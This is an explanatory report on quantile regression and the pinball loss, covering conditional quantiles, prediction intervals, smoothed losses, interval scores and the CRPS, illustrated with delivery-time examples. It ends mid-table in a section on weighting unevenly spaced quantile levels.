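# Pinball loss and quantile regression: training predictors of uncertainty and choosing their quantile levels

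## Quantiles, intervals and what a predictor of uncertainty outputs

Quantile regression predicts a chosen point in the distribution of possible outcomes, whereas ordinary regression predicts their average. For example, a model for the 0.9 quantile of delivery time should output a number of minutes that nine in ten deliveries do not exceed. Training at several quantiles gives a rough picture of the uncertainty: a typical value, a range for the middle half of outcomes, and a wider range that should contain nearly all of them. The method began in econometrics in the 1970s. Machine-learning researchers now use it with neural networks in fields including parcel logistics and research on the internal workings of language models.

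### Why one number is not enough

A food delivery app usually predicts the delivery time as a single number, such as 30 minutes, which forecasters call a point forecast. Lu (2021), in *Improving ETA Prediction Accuracy for Long-tail Events*, describes the problem with this at the delivery company DoorDash. Most orders arrive within 30 minutes, but a long tail of them takes more than 60. An estimate that is too short leaves customers waiting for late food, and one that is too long discourages them from ordering. To balance these two errors, the company needs to know how likely each one is, and a point forecast doesn't include that information. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, makes the same criticism of business forecasting, with the example of a sales manager who wants a single target for demand even though too much stock is expensive to hold and too little loses sales.

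The gap matters most when two options share a point forecast. Suppose two couriers both average 30 minutes, but one is always within five minutes of that and the other takes anywhere from 15 to 70. Ye, Hijazi and Van Hentenryck (2026), in *Conformal Predictive Distributions for Contextual Order Fulfillment Optimization*, study a similar choice for a retailer that must pick a warehouse or store and a carrier before it knows when the parcel will arrive. Using more than five million order records, they predicted the probabilities of a range of outcomes for each order, then chose a single date from that range, giving extra weight to late errors. The share of late deliveries predicted in advance rose from 3.8% to 79.4%. Both a better model and a deliberately cautious choice of date contributed to this increase, but the cautious choice was possible only because the model output more than one number.

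### From nine deliveries to a conditional quantile

Suppose nine past deliveries from one restaurant took 18, 20, 22, 24, 26, 28, 31, 38 and 63 minutes. Their distribution describes which values occur and how often. The cumulative distribution function (CDF), F(y), is the share of deliveries that took y minutes or less. F(20) is 2/9, F(31) is 7/9, and F reaches 1 at 63 minutes.

Quantiles invert the CDF, going from a share of outcomes to a value. The quantile at level τ, where τ is between 0 and 1, is the smallest value y for which F(y) ≥ τ. The quantile at level 0.5 is the median, which in this list is 26 minutes, since F(24) is 4/9 and F(26) is 5/9. The 0.25 quantile is 22 minutes and the 0.75 quantile is 31. The distance between them, 9 minutes, is the interquartile range (IQR), which measures the spread of the middle half of the outcomes. Percentiles are quantiles with levels on a scale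 of 0 to 100. Quantiles computed from a finite list like this one are empirical quantiles, which estimate the quantiles of all the deliveries the restaurant could ever make.

The mean of the nine delivery times is 30 minutes, four more than the median, because of the single slow order. If that order had taken 630 minutes, the mean would have risen to 93 while the median stayed at 26. *Quantile regression 40 years on* (Koenker, 2016) explains that outcomes on either side of the median can move without changing it, as long as none crosses it. Quantiles near the ends are more sensitive to extreme values. With only nine deliveries, the 0.975 quantile is the slowest time, so it would have risen to 630 as well.

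The numbers so far describe the restaurant's deliveries in general, but the customer wants to know about tonight's. Suppose it rained during four of the nine deliveries, the ones that took 24, 31, 38 and 63 minutes.

| Deliveries | 0.25 quantile | Median | 0.75 quantile | IQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 22 | 26 | 31 | 9 |
| Five in dry weather | 20 | 22 | 26 | 6 |
| Four in rain | 24 | 31 | 38 | 14 |

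The lower two rows hold conditional quantiles, which are quantiles of the outcomes for one given input, here the weather. Rain raises the typical time by nine minutes and more than doubles the spread. The overall median of 26 minutes describes neither kind of evening well.

With two kinds of weather and plenty of orders, sorting each group would be enough. A real forecaster also knows the distance, the hour, the restaurant and how many couriers are free, and most combinations of these occur once or never, so there are too few orders to sort. The forecaster needs a function that takes the inputs and returns the quantile, fitted to all the data together. The ordinary quantile of a list is the solution to a simple minimisation problem, and *Regression Quantiles* (Bassett and Koenker, 1978) extended that problem to linear models, which predict with a weighted sum of the inputs. Fitting a line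 by minimising the absolute errors, rather than their squares, goes back to Boscovich in the eighteenth century, but as far as Koenker knew, nobody before the mid-1970s had thought it interesting to do this for levels other than the median. Machine-learning researchers call the quantity being minimised the pinball loss, because its graph is two straight lines that meet at a point.

### Prediction intervals, coverage and confidence intervals

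Two quantiles form an interval. For example, 2.5% of outcomes fall below the 0.025 quantile and 2.5% fall above the 0.975 quantile, so 95% fall between them. Out of 1,000 deliveries, about 25 would be faster than the lower value, about 25 would be slower than the upper value, and about 950 would fall in between. In general, an interval that should contain a share 1 − α of outcomes runs from the α/2 quantile to the 1 − α/2 quantile.

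Statisticians call an interval central when it leaves out the same share of outcomes at each end. A central 95% interval therefore runs from the 0.025 quantile to the 0.975 quantile. The levels 0.01 and 0.96 also enclose 95% of outcomes, but they leave out 1% below and 4% above. A central interval need not be symmetric around the median. For a right-skewed quantity such as delivery time, the lower end may lie ten minutes below the median and the upper end forty minutes above it. *Conformal Predictive Distributions for Order Fulfillment Time Forecasting* (Ye, Hijazi and Van Hentenryck, 2025) builds its 95% interval for delivery dates from the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles. It also gives uses for single quantiles: the 10th percentile for best-case planning, the median for the date that the customer sees, and the 90th percentile for deciding on buffer stock.

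Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the predicted intervals. If a model issues 1,000 intervals at 95% and only 870 contain the actual delivery time, its coverage is 87%, and the intervals are too narrow or in the wrong place. Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021) note in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* that a model that always returns the entire range of possible values meets the coverage requirement but is useless, so they also measure the average width of the intervals.

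All of these are prediction intervals, meaning ranges that should contain a new outcome with a stated probability. A confidence interval is a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the true median delivery time on rainy evenings. Four rainy deliveries give only a rough estimate of that median, but with 10,000, its 95% confidence interval might run from 30.7 to 31.3 minutes. The next rainy delivery can still take 24 minutes or 63, so its prediction interval might run from 20 to 70 minutes, and more data will not shrink it to a point. Anyone who read "31 minutes, 95% interval 30.7 to 31.3" as a forecast for their own delivery would be badly misled.

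Writers nevertheless sometimes use one term for the other. Chatfield cited a forecasting textbook that used "confidence interval" for a range around a future value. Chatfield preferred "prediction interval" because "confidence interval" usually refers to fixed parameters. Machine learning papers often mix the terms. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) calls the ranges between two predicted quantiles 90% and 95% confidence intervals. *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (2026) uses both terms for the same range within a few lines. This report uses "prediction interval" for the range between two predicted quantiles, whatever the original work called it, and keeps "confidence interval" for its narrower sense.

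### What the model outputs, and what each choice assumes

Most of the predictors in the later sections are neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, arranged in successive layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list, called its activations. Training changes the weights step by step to lower a loss, which is a score for how wrong the outputs are. A network that makes several predictions often has a trunk, the layers that all the predictions share, followed by a separate head for each prediction, which contains the output layers for that prediction.

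A common way to output uncertainty is to give a network two heads. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, describes a network in which one head predicts a mean and the other a variance, the average squared distance from the mean. These determine a Gaussian distribution, the symmetric bell curve, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The resulting interval can fit the data poorly. The nine deliveries have a mean of 30 minutes and a standard deviation of about 13, so their Gaussian interval runs from roughly 4.5 to 55.5 minutes. No delivery took close to 4.5 minutes, and the one that was really late took longer than 55.5.

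Chatfield advises checking that errors are at least approximately Gaussian before using an interval of this form. The check is still needed with a large sample. *Using Statistics*, a University of Texas guide to common mistakes, explains that in a large sample the estimate of a mean is fairly robust to non-Gaussian errors, but a prediction interval is less robust because it depends directly on the shape of the outcome distribution.

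In *Precision in Motion*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) assumed a better shape for DoorDash's arrival times. They chose the Weibull distribution, whose three parameters allow a long tail on one side. Their first model sometimes put the minimum delivery time below zero, which implied some chance of food arriving within a minute of the order. They attributed this to overfitting and to the awkward way the parameters enter the loss. With a different loss, the model closely recovered the parameters of simulated deliveries, predicting a shape value of 3.22 when the true value was 3.37. This suggests that assuming a fixed shape can work, but the simulated deliveries were drawn from a Weibull distribution, so the test could not show whether real deliveries follow one.

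Another way to estimate uncertainty is to run the predictor many times with some randomness in it and look at the spread of the answers. One option Jiang and colleagues explored was switching off random parts of the network on each run. A related approach trains several networks from different random starting points and compares their predictions. This can bring back the assumption of a bell curve, since a simple version that Dewolf and colleagues describe puts the mean and variance of the networks' predictions into the Gaussian formula.

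Sampling a language model's answers requires no assumption about the shape of their distribution, because each answer is a draw from it. But sampling takes a lot of computation, because the model writes a number in pieces, often one digit at a time, and each piece requires another pass through the network. Piskorz and colleagues drew 100 samples for every input to estimate the distribution.

The definition of a quantile does not depend on the shape of the distribution. "The value that 90% of outcomes do not exceed" makes sense for a bell curve, a skewed distribution, or one with two separate humps. For this reason, *A hybrid Graph-based Machine Learning Model for predicting Delivery Times* (2026) proposes quantile regression as a next step, so that each route can have an interval suited to its own errors instead of one fixed margin on both sides of the estimate.

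The model still needs some form for the link between inputs and quantiles, which was a weighted sum in 1978 and is usually a neural network today. It also outputs only the levels that its designer chose. Dewolf and colleagues list as a drawback of direct interval methods that a new confidence level generally requires retraining. Choosing many levels reduces this limitation. *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context* (2026), for example, represents the whole distribution by a dense grid of quantiles.

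Piskorz and colleagues' predictor is a probe, a small model trained to predict some property of another model from its internal activations, usually without changing that other model. It takes activations from a language model that has just processed a series of numbers, and predicts seven quantiles of the number the language model would generate next.

Part of the probe's training uses cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicting categories. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct category. A probability of 0.8 gives a loss of about 0.22, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. In the probe, the categories are orders of magnitude, such as tens or hundreds. Cross-entropy does not depend on how far apart the categories are, so when the answer is "tens", a guess of "thousands" can give the same loss as a guess of "hundreds". The pinball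 loss does grow with the distance between the prediction and the outcome.

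## How the pinball loss leads a prediction to a quantile

The pinball loss multiplies the size of an error by τ when the prediction is too low, and by 1 − τ when it is too high. For the 0.9 quantile of delivery time, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. A prediction of 30 minutes gives a loss of 9 if the delivery takes 40 minutes, and a loss of 1 if it takes 20. Since the loss weights errors nine times as heavily when the prediction is too low, the prediction with the lowest average loss is longer than about nine in ten delivery times.

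### The formula

Let y be the outcome and q the prediction. Steinwart and Christmann (2011), in *Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss*, define the loss in two cases:

L(y, q) = τ(y − q) if y ≥ q

L(y, q) = (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q

As q rises, the loss falls with slope −τ until q reaches y, where it is zero, and then rises with slope 1 − τ. A larger τ makes the falling line steeper and the rising line flatter, so the best prediction moves up. The same loss fits on one line:

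L(y, q) = max(τ(y − q), (1 − τ)(q − y))

One of the two terms is always zero or negative, so the maximum selects the one that applies.

The two weights are easy to confuse. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) gives the right formula but describes τ as the weight on overestimates. Koenker makes a similar slip, writing that the share of positive residuals (outcome minus prediction) is about τ, when that is the share of negative ones. A quick check is to imagine τ close to 1. The prediction should then be high, which happens only if τ multiplies the errors of predictions that are too low.

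At τ = 0.5 both weights are 0.5, so the pinball loss is half the absolute error, and minimising it gives the median. *Canopy Tree Height Estimation Using Quantile Regression* (Schrödter, Pauls and Gieseke, 2026) starts from a model that predicts tree heights from satellite images. The model was first trained with the Huber loss, which squares small errors and grows linearly for large ones, so minimising it gives a value between the mean and the median. Its predictions were above the measured height in about 58% of cases. After further training with the pinball loss at 0.5, the share was 50%. The mean absolute error was 1.90 metres both before and after, so a model can match another on average error and still be off as an estimate of the median.

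### Where the gradient is zero

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the prediction rises. Training moves the prediction in the direction opposite to the gradient, so a negative gradient raises the prediction. For one outcome, the gradient of the pinball loss is −τ if the outcome is above the prediction and 1 − τ if it is below.

Now average over all possible outcomes. A share F(q) of them lies below q, and a share 1 − F(q) lies above. The expected gradient is

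−τ(1 − F(q)) + (1 − τ)F(q) = F(q) − τ

The gradient F(q) − τ is zero where F(q) = τ, which defines the τ quantile. If τ is 0.8 and 60% of outcomes lie below the prediction, the gradient is −0.2 and training raises the prediction; if 90% lie below, the gradient is +0.1 and training lowers it. Since F never decreases, the expected loss has no suboptimal local minima where training could get stuck.

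With a finite list of outcomes, F rises in jumps and may pass τ without equalling it. For the nine deliveries in the previous section, F is 2/9 just below 22 minutes and 3/9 at 22. For τ = 0.25, the gradient therefore changes from negative to positive at 22, the 0.25 quantile.

### Ten outcomes worked by hand

Suppose the outcomes are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, and τ is 0.8. At q = 5, the outcomes 6 to 10 exceed q by a total of 15, which adds 0.8 × 15 = 12 to the loss. The outcomes 1 to 4 fall below q by a total of 10, which adds 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the total loss is 14.

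| Prediction q | Loss from outcomes above | Loss from outcomes below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 14 |
| 6 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 11 |
| 7 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 8 |
| 8.5 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 8 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 9 |

Between 8 and 9, two outcomes lie above and eight below. Raising the prediction within this range lowers the loss on the outcomes above by 2 × 0.8 per unit and raises the loss on the outcomes below by 8 × 0.2 per unit. These cancel, so every value from 8 to 9 is a minimiser. Koenker follows the convention of taking the smallest, which is 8. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, accept any minimiser as the quantile. A network trained by small steps may stop anywhere in the range, depending on where it started. The minimiser is unique when the outcomes have a continuous distribution with positive probability in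 every small interval around the quantile.

If the outcome 10 becomes 1000, the loss rises by 792 at every prediction up to 10. The minimisers are therefore still the predictions from 8 to 9, where the loss is now 800 instead of 8. The mean, which minimises the squared error, rises from 5.5 to 104.5.

The difference comes from the gradients. The gradient of the squared error is twice the distance between prediction and outcome. Suppose the prediction is 5 and training moves it by 0.1 times the gradient after each outcome. An outcome of 1000 then moves the prediction up by 199 under the squared error, but by only 0.08 under the pinball loss, the same as an outcome of 6 would.

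As with the median, the quantile moves only when an outcome crosses it. If the outcome 1 had become 1000 instead, the range of minimisers would have moved up only one place in the list, to between 9 and 10.

In *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction*, Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues (2025) compared the two losses on a large scale by training a language model to predict prices from product descriptions, once with the squared error and once with the pinball loss at many levels. With the pinball loss, they used the predicted median as the single estimate, and the mean percentage error fell from 20.8% to 16.9% on Amazon products and from 9.8% to 6.3% on used cars. They attributed this partly to the median's resistance to outliers and partly to the extra training signal from the other levels. The measure also favours the median somewhat, since it counts absolute rather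 than squared errors.

### From one quantile to conditional quantiles

At τ = 0.5, the best single prediction for all nine deliveries is 26 minutes, with a total pinball loss of 38. A model that knows the weather can output one number for dry evenings and another for rainy ones. It reaches its lowest loss, 31, by predicting the median of each group, which is 22 minutes for dry evenings and anything from 31 to 38 minutes for rainy ones.

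The same argument works for any number of inputs. The expected loss is an average, over the inputs, of the expected loss at each one. A model that can choose its output separately for every input can therefore minimise the expected loss at each one, and the output that does so is the conditional quantile. Steinwart and Christmann state that if each conditional quantile is unique, the function that returns it is the only one with the lowest possible expected loss, apart from changes on a set of inputs with total probability zero.

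In practice, training only gets close to the lowest loss. Steinwart and Christmann note that this does not, in general, guarantee a prediction usefully close to the quantile. They prove a bound on the distance when the outcomes lie in a bounded range and enough of them fall near the quantile on both sides. In the most common case, the average distance from the true quantile is at most a constant times the square root of the excess loss, which is the loss above the lowest possible value. Reducing the bound tenfold therefore requires reducing the excess loss a hundredfold. The square root appears because the expected loss is nearly flat at its minimum. A prediction that is off by a small distance δ adds about δ² times half the density of outcomes there. Where outcomes are sparse, large errors therefore add little to the loss, which is one reason the outer quantiles are harder to learn.

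The training set must also be large relative to the flexibility of the model. If each input occurs once and the model can memorise the training set, it reaches a loss of zero by returning the observed outcome at every quantile level. Its predicted 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles are then equal, so the interval between them has no width.

### What a restricted model returns

A model that is too simple cannot return every conditional quantile. Angrist, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2004), in *Quantile Regression under Misspecification, with an Application to the U.S. Wage Structure*, worked out what a linear model returns instead. Least squares is known to give the straight line closest to the true conditional mean, in the sense of the smallest average squared distance. They proved that the pinball loss gives the line closest to the true conditional quantile in a similar sense, but with weights.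 The fitted line minimises

E[w(X) · (line at X − true quantile at X)²]

Here X is the input and w(X) is approximately half the density of outcomes at the true quantile. The line therefore fits best at common inputs whose outcomes cluster tightly around the quantile. If delivery times vary more over longer distances, the line will follow the true quantile more closely for short trips than for long ones.

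A restricted model can be right overall but wrong for particular conditions. Koenker shows that if a linear model includes a constant term, the share of training outcomes below the fitted line differs from τ by at most the number of fitted coefficients divided by the number of examples. With the single prediction of 26 minutes, four of the nine deliveries were faster, four were slower and one took exactly 26 minutes. But three of the five dry deliveries were faster, against only one of the four in rain. The prediction is too high for dry evenings and too low for wet ones, which a test of the overall share would not reveal.

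### The kink at zero error

The gradient for one example jumps from −τ to 1 − τ as the prediction rises past the outcome. When the two are equal, the loss has a corner, and Koenker notes that any number from −τ to 1 − τ is a valid slope there. Zrnic and Candès use 1 − τ. The choice seldom matters for continuous outcomes, because a prediction almost never equals the outcome exactly.

The jump matters more for how training settles. With the squared error, the average gradient shrinks steadily as the prediction approaches the mean, so the steps get smaller. With the pinball loss and a finite list, the gradient does not shrink this way. At the 0.25 level for the nine deliveries, the gradients add up to −0.25 just below 22 minutes and +0.75 just above. If each step is a multiple of the gradient, the prediction will keep crossing back and forth over 22 minutes unless that multiple shrinks during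 training.

*Smoothed Quantile Regression with Large-Scale Inference* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem for linear models. Statisticians usually avoid gradients and fit these models by linear programming, which handles straight-line losses exactly, but the computation grows with the cube of the number of inputs. The paper's example is a dataset of monthly US share returns with more than four million observations and 920 inputs. On a personal computer, a standard solver may run out of memory or take too long with half of that data.

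### Smoothing the kink

Smoothed losses replace the jump in the gradient with a gradual rise. One version starts from a third way of writing the pinball loss, τ(y − q) + max(0, q − y). Vedula and colleagues replace the maximum with the softplus function, a curve that bends gently where the maximum has its corner:

τ(y − q) + α log(1 + e^((q − y)/α))

The smoothing parameter α sets the width of the bend, and the loss approaches the pinball loss as α shrinks to zero. The formula printed in their paper has an extra factor of α before the softplus term, which would prevent this convergence. The gradient is S((q − y)/α) − τ, where S is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Far from the outcome, the gradient is still close to −τ or 1 − τ, so outliers have limited influence.

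Convolution smoothing is a more general method that replaces the loss at each error with a weighted average of the losses at nearby errors. Fernandes, Guerre and Horta introduced it in *Smoothing quantile regressions* (2019). A function called the kernel sets the weights, and a bandwidth h sets how far the averaging reaches. With a logistic kernel and h = α, this gives exactly the softplus loss. An older method by Horowitz smoothed only the jump in the formula and could create extra dips in the loss. Xuming He and colleagues show that convolution smoothing avoids this if the kernel is never negative.

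Smoothing also changes the answer slightly. The expected gradient of the smoothed loss is the probability that the outcome plus noise falls below q, minus τ, where the noise is h times a random draw from the kernel, which is itself a probability distribution. Minimizing the smoothed loss therefore gives the exact τ quantile of the outcomes with noise added, and noise usually spreads outcomes out. For example, if the outcomes and the kernel both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the true 0.975 quantile is 1.960, but the smoothed loss gives 1.970 with h = 0.1 and 1.999 with h = 0.2. Doubling h makes the bias about four times as large, and the outer quantiles move away from the median.

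He and colleagues find the same pattern in linear models, where the total error is of order √(p/n) + h² for p inputs and n examples. More data reduces only the first term, so the bandwidth has to shrink as the data grow. With 10 inputs and 100,000 examples, and ignoring constants, the two terms are equal at h = 0.1. *High-Dimensional Composite Quantile Regression* (2022) also bounds the shift in the quantile at order h². Both *High-Dimensional Quantile Regression* (2021) and *Sparse Convoluted Smooth Hybrid Quantile-Expectile Regression in High Dimensions* (2026) find that the bias falls mainly on the constant term of a linear model. This makes sense if the spread of outcomes is the same for every input, because the added noise then moves every conditional quantile by the same amount. Such a shift would have little effect on a study of which inputs matter, but it would put both ends of a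 prediction interval slightly in the wrong place.

### The quantile Huber loss

Dabney and colleagues, who suspected that the kink might limit performance with neural networks, smoothed it differently. They trained a network to predict quantiles of the total future reward in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Their quantile Huber loss squares errors smaller than a threshold κ and grows linearly beyond it, with the weights τ and 1 − τ applied as before. On Atari video games, the network's median score was 33% higher than that of C51, a leading earlier method. The two methods also represent the distribution of rewards differently, so the gain does not measure the effect of smoothing alone.

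The threshold affects what the loss estimates. If κ is larger than every error, the loss is an asymmetric squared error, whose minimiser is called an expectile. At τ = 0.5 the expectile is the mean. The ten outcomes at τ = 0.8 show the effect:

| Loss | Minimiser for 1 to 10 | Minimiser after 10 becomes 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pinball | 8 to 9 | 8 to 9 |
| Softplus, α = 0.1 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Softplus, α = 1 | 8.6 | 8.9 |
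| Quantile Huber, κ = 1 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Quantile Huber, κ = 3 | 7.6 | 7.8 |
| Asymmetric squared error | 7.2 | 311 |
| Squared error | 5.5 | 104.5 |

With κ = 3, only seven of the ten outcomes lie below the prediction, so a model trained this way would fall short of its nominal level. The softplus minimisers all stay between 8 and 9, where eight of the ten outcomes lie below them. The quantile Huber loss can also have more than one minimiser. *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (2024) gives the example of an outcome that is −1 or 1 with equal probability. With τ = 0.5 and κ = 0.5, every prediction from −0.5 to 0.5 minimises the loss.

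*A Robust Quantile Huber Loss With Interpretable Parameter Adjustment* (Malekzadeh, Plataniotis and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers often choose the threshold by rule of thumb or by trying several values. It proposes a related loss whose parameter comes from an estimate of the noise in the predictions and targets.

### How much smoothing to use

Vedula and colleagues tried values of α from 0.00001 to 0.1 and saw no significant effect. They chose 0.01 as a compromise between staying close to the true pinball loss and keeping the gradients numerically stable. With α at 0.00001, the loss is barely smoothed, so the kink seems to have done little harm in their training. One likely reason is that a network's weights respond to the combined gradient of many examples, which changes more gradually than any single example's gradient.

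The effect of setting α to 0.01 depends on the scale of the target. Their model predicted the logarithm of the price, so, assuming natural logarithms, α = 0.01 is equivalent to adding noise with a standard deviation of about 1.8% of the price. That is small compared with a typical error of 6% for used cars or 17% for Amazon products. The same setting would have almost no effect on a model that predicts prices in dollars, and it would badly distort one whose targets range from 0 to 0.05.

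The finding that α = 0.1 also made no difference is harder to apply to prediction intervals. Even if the price were perfectly predictable, the added noise would put the 0.975 quantile 44% above it and the 0.025 quantile 31% below. That interval would be about 75% of the price wide, whereas the 95% intervals for used cars averaged 20% with α = 0.01. The median would hardly move because the noise is symmetric, so an unchanged median error is poor evidence that a given amount of smoothing is safe for the outer quantile levels.

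## What a set of quantile levels estimates

Minimising the pinball loss at one level gives one quantile. A model that predicts several quantiles has one output for each level, and training minimises the sum or average of their losses. Piskorz and colleagues chose seven levels for their probe: 0.025, 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.95 and 0.975. The levels determine which intervals a user can read directly from the output. They also determine how much each part of the distribution counts in training, because a region with many levels contributes many losses to the total.

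### Reading the seven levels

Suppose a model with these levels makes the following prediction for one delivery.

| Level | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 17 | 18 | 23 | 28 | 35 | 55 | 65 |

The median is 28 minutes, and the IQR is 35 − 23 = 12 minutes. The levels 0.05 and 0.95 give a 90% prediction interval of 18 to 55 minutes, and 0.025 and 0.975 give a 95% interval of 17 to 65. Piskorz and colleagues chose the set of levels to get these four estimates. Other pairs give non-central intervals, such as a 70% interval of 18 to 35 minutes.

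A central 80% interval needs the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles, which this model does not predict. The usual way to estimate them is linear interpolation. Level 0.1 is a quarter of the way from 0.05 to 0.25, so the estimate is a quarter of the way from 18 to 23, or 19.25 minutes. Level 0.9 is three quarters of the way from 0.75 to 0.95, which gives 50 minutes.

Interpolation assumes that outcomes are spread evenly between neighbouring quantiles. In most distributions, outcomes thin out towards the tails, so the true 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles lie closer to the median than the interpolated ones. If outcomes are normally distributed and all seven predicted quantiles are exact, the interpolated 80% interval extends 1.40 standard deviations on each side of the mean instead of 1.28, and contains 84% of outcomes.

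The interpolation code also has to match the levels. The formula printed by Vedula and colleagues finds the neighbouring levels from τ(K − 1), where K is the number of levels. This is correct only if the lowest level is 0 and the highest is 1. With their example of a coarse set, the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, a request for level 0.73 would return the estimate for level 0.684 if the levels are counted from zero. With the 200 levels in their experiments, the error in the level is at most about 0.005.

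Interpolation can't estimate quantiles beyond the outermost levels. The model above predicts that 2.5% of deliveries will take more than 65 minutes, but those deliveries could take 66 minutes or 600. To get a 99% interval, the user has to assume a shape for the tail.

The mean has the same problem, since it is the average of the quantiles over all levels from 0 to 1, including the most extreme. A few very slow deliveries among thousands can raise the mean without moving any of the seven quantiles. Estimating the mean from a set of quantiles therefore requires an assumption about the tails. *Revisiting Tabular Deep Regression* (2026) describes the typical approach, which is to average the predicted quantiles with equal weights. The error depends on which levels are used.

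### Two pinball losses make an interval score

Forecasters often judge a prediction interval by its interval score, which Fakoor, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*, trace back to Winkler in 1972. For an interval from l to u that should contain a share 1 − α of outcomes, the score is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome y to the interval)

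The distance is zero if y falls inside the interval. Lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so each minute by which the outcome misses the interval adds as much to the score as 40 minutes of width.

This score is proportional to the sum of two pinball losses, one for l at level α/2 and one for u at level 1 − α/2. The proof has three cases.

If y is inside the interval: (α/2)(y − l) + (α/2)(u − y) = (α/2)(u − l)

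If y is above u: (α/2)(y − l) + (1 − α/2)(y − u) = (α/2)(u − l) + (y − u)

If y is below l: (1 − α/2)(l − y) + (α/2)(u − y) = (α/2)(u − l) + (l − y)

The sum is always α/2 times the width, plus the distance from y to the interval. Multiplying it by 2/α gives the interval score.

For example, take the interval [2, 10], an outcome of 12 and α = 0.05. The pinball loss is 0.025 × 10 = 0.25 for the lower end and 0.975 × 2 = 1.95 for the upper end. Their sum times 40 is 2.2 × 40 = 88, which equals the interval score computed directly, 8 + 40 × 2 = 88. With an outcome of 7, the losses are 0.125 and 0.075, and their sum times 40 is 8, the width of the interval.

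Training a model with the pinball loss at levels 0.025 and 0.975 also minimises the interval score of its 95% intervals, so the loss needs no separate term for width or coverage.

Papers scale the score differently. For the 95% interval [2, 10] and the outcome 12, the formula above gives 88. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula. Fakoor and colleagues multiply this score by α, which gives 4.4. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) uses the sum of the two pinball losses, 2.2. The scaling does not affect which of two models has the better 95% intervals, but it can change the relative weights of intervals with different values of α when their scores are added.

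### From the interval score to the CRPS

Bracher and colleagues combine the median and K central intervals into a weighted interval score (WIS). They multiply each interval score by α/2, which cancels the factor 2/α, and the absolute error of the median by 1/2. They then add the results and divide by K + 1/2.

| Prediction | Range in minutes | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
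| Median | 28 | 12 | 0.5 | 6.00 |
| 50% interval | 23 to 35 | 12 + 4 × 5 = 32 | 0.25 | 8.00 |
| 90% interval | 18 to 55 | 37 | 0.05 | 1.85 |
| 95% interval | 17 to 65 | 48 | 0.025 | 1.20 |

The contributions add up to 17.05, which is also the sum of the seven pinball losses. Dividing by 3.5 gives a WIS of 4.87 minutes, twice the average pinball loss. If the model had predicted 28 minutes at all seven levels, the WIS would have been 12 minutes, the absolute error of a 28-minute point forecast.

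As the number of evenly spaced levels grows, the WIS approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), whose usual definition does not mention quantiles:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here F is the predicted CDF. The term 1{y ≤ x} is 0 when x is below the outcome y and 1 otherwise, which is the CDF of a forecast that gave the outcome a probability of 1. The CRPS therefore measures the gap between the forecast and a perfect one.

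Fakoor and colleagues credit Laio and Tamea (2007) with observing that the CRPS equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all levels, and they give a full proof. The main step is a change in the order of integration. If the predicted quantile Q(τ) at level τ is below y, the pinball loss is τ(y − Q(τ)), which is the integral of τ over x from Q(τ) to y. For a fixed x below y, the levels that contribute are those from 0 to F(x), and the integral of τ over them is F(x)²/2. For a fixed x above y, the same argument gives (1 − F(x))²/2. Integrating over all x gives half the CRPS.

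A model trained on the sum of pinball losses therefore minimises the WIS exactly and the CRPS approximately. Fakoor and colleagues add that the approximation improves with more levels.

Like the pinball loss, the WIS and the CRPS grow with the distance between prediction and outcome, while the logarithmic score, the counterpart of cross-entropy, ignores that distance. Bracher and colleagues compare the scores on two forecasts of a count such as hospital beds. Forecast F has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and G has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. If the outcome is 190, F has the better logarithmic score because its heavier tail makes 190 slightly more plausible. G has the better WIS, 87.8 compared with 103.9 for F, because its quantiles are closer to 190. Bracher and colleagues suggest that G was also more useful for a hospital, since its 0.95 quantile was 128 beds,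 compared with 118 for F.

### What an uneven set does to the objective

Fakoor and colleagues link the WIS to the CRPS without adjusting for the spacing of the levels. If the levels are evenly spaced, the adjustment only multiplies the total by a constant. The probe's seven levels are unevenly spaced, so the adjustment changes the objective.

The CRPS is an average over all levels from 0 to 1, so each level in a set should have a weight proportional to the width of the range it represents. A simple rule is to assign every level between 0 and 1 to the nearest one in the set. The level 0.05 then represents the range from 0.0375 (halfway to 0.025) to 0.15 (halfway to 0.25), which is 11.25% of the total. With equal weights, each of the seven levels counts for 1/7, or 14.3%.

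| Level | Share of the CRPS | Share with equal weights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 and 0.975, each | 3.75% | 14.3% | 3.8 |
| 0.05 and 0.95, each | 11.25% | 14.3% | 1.27 |
| 0.25 and 0.75, each | 22.5% | 14.3% | 0.63 |
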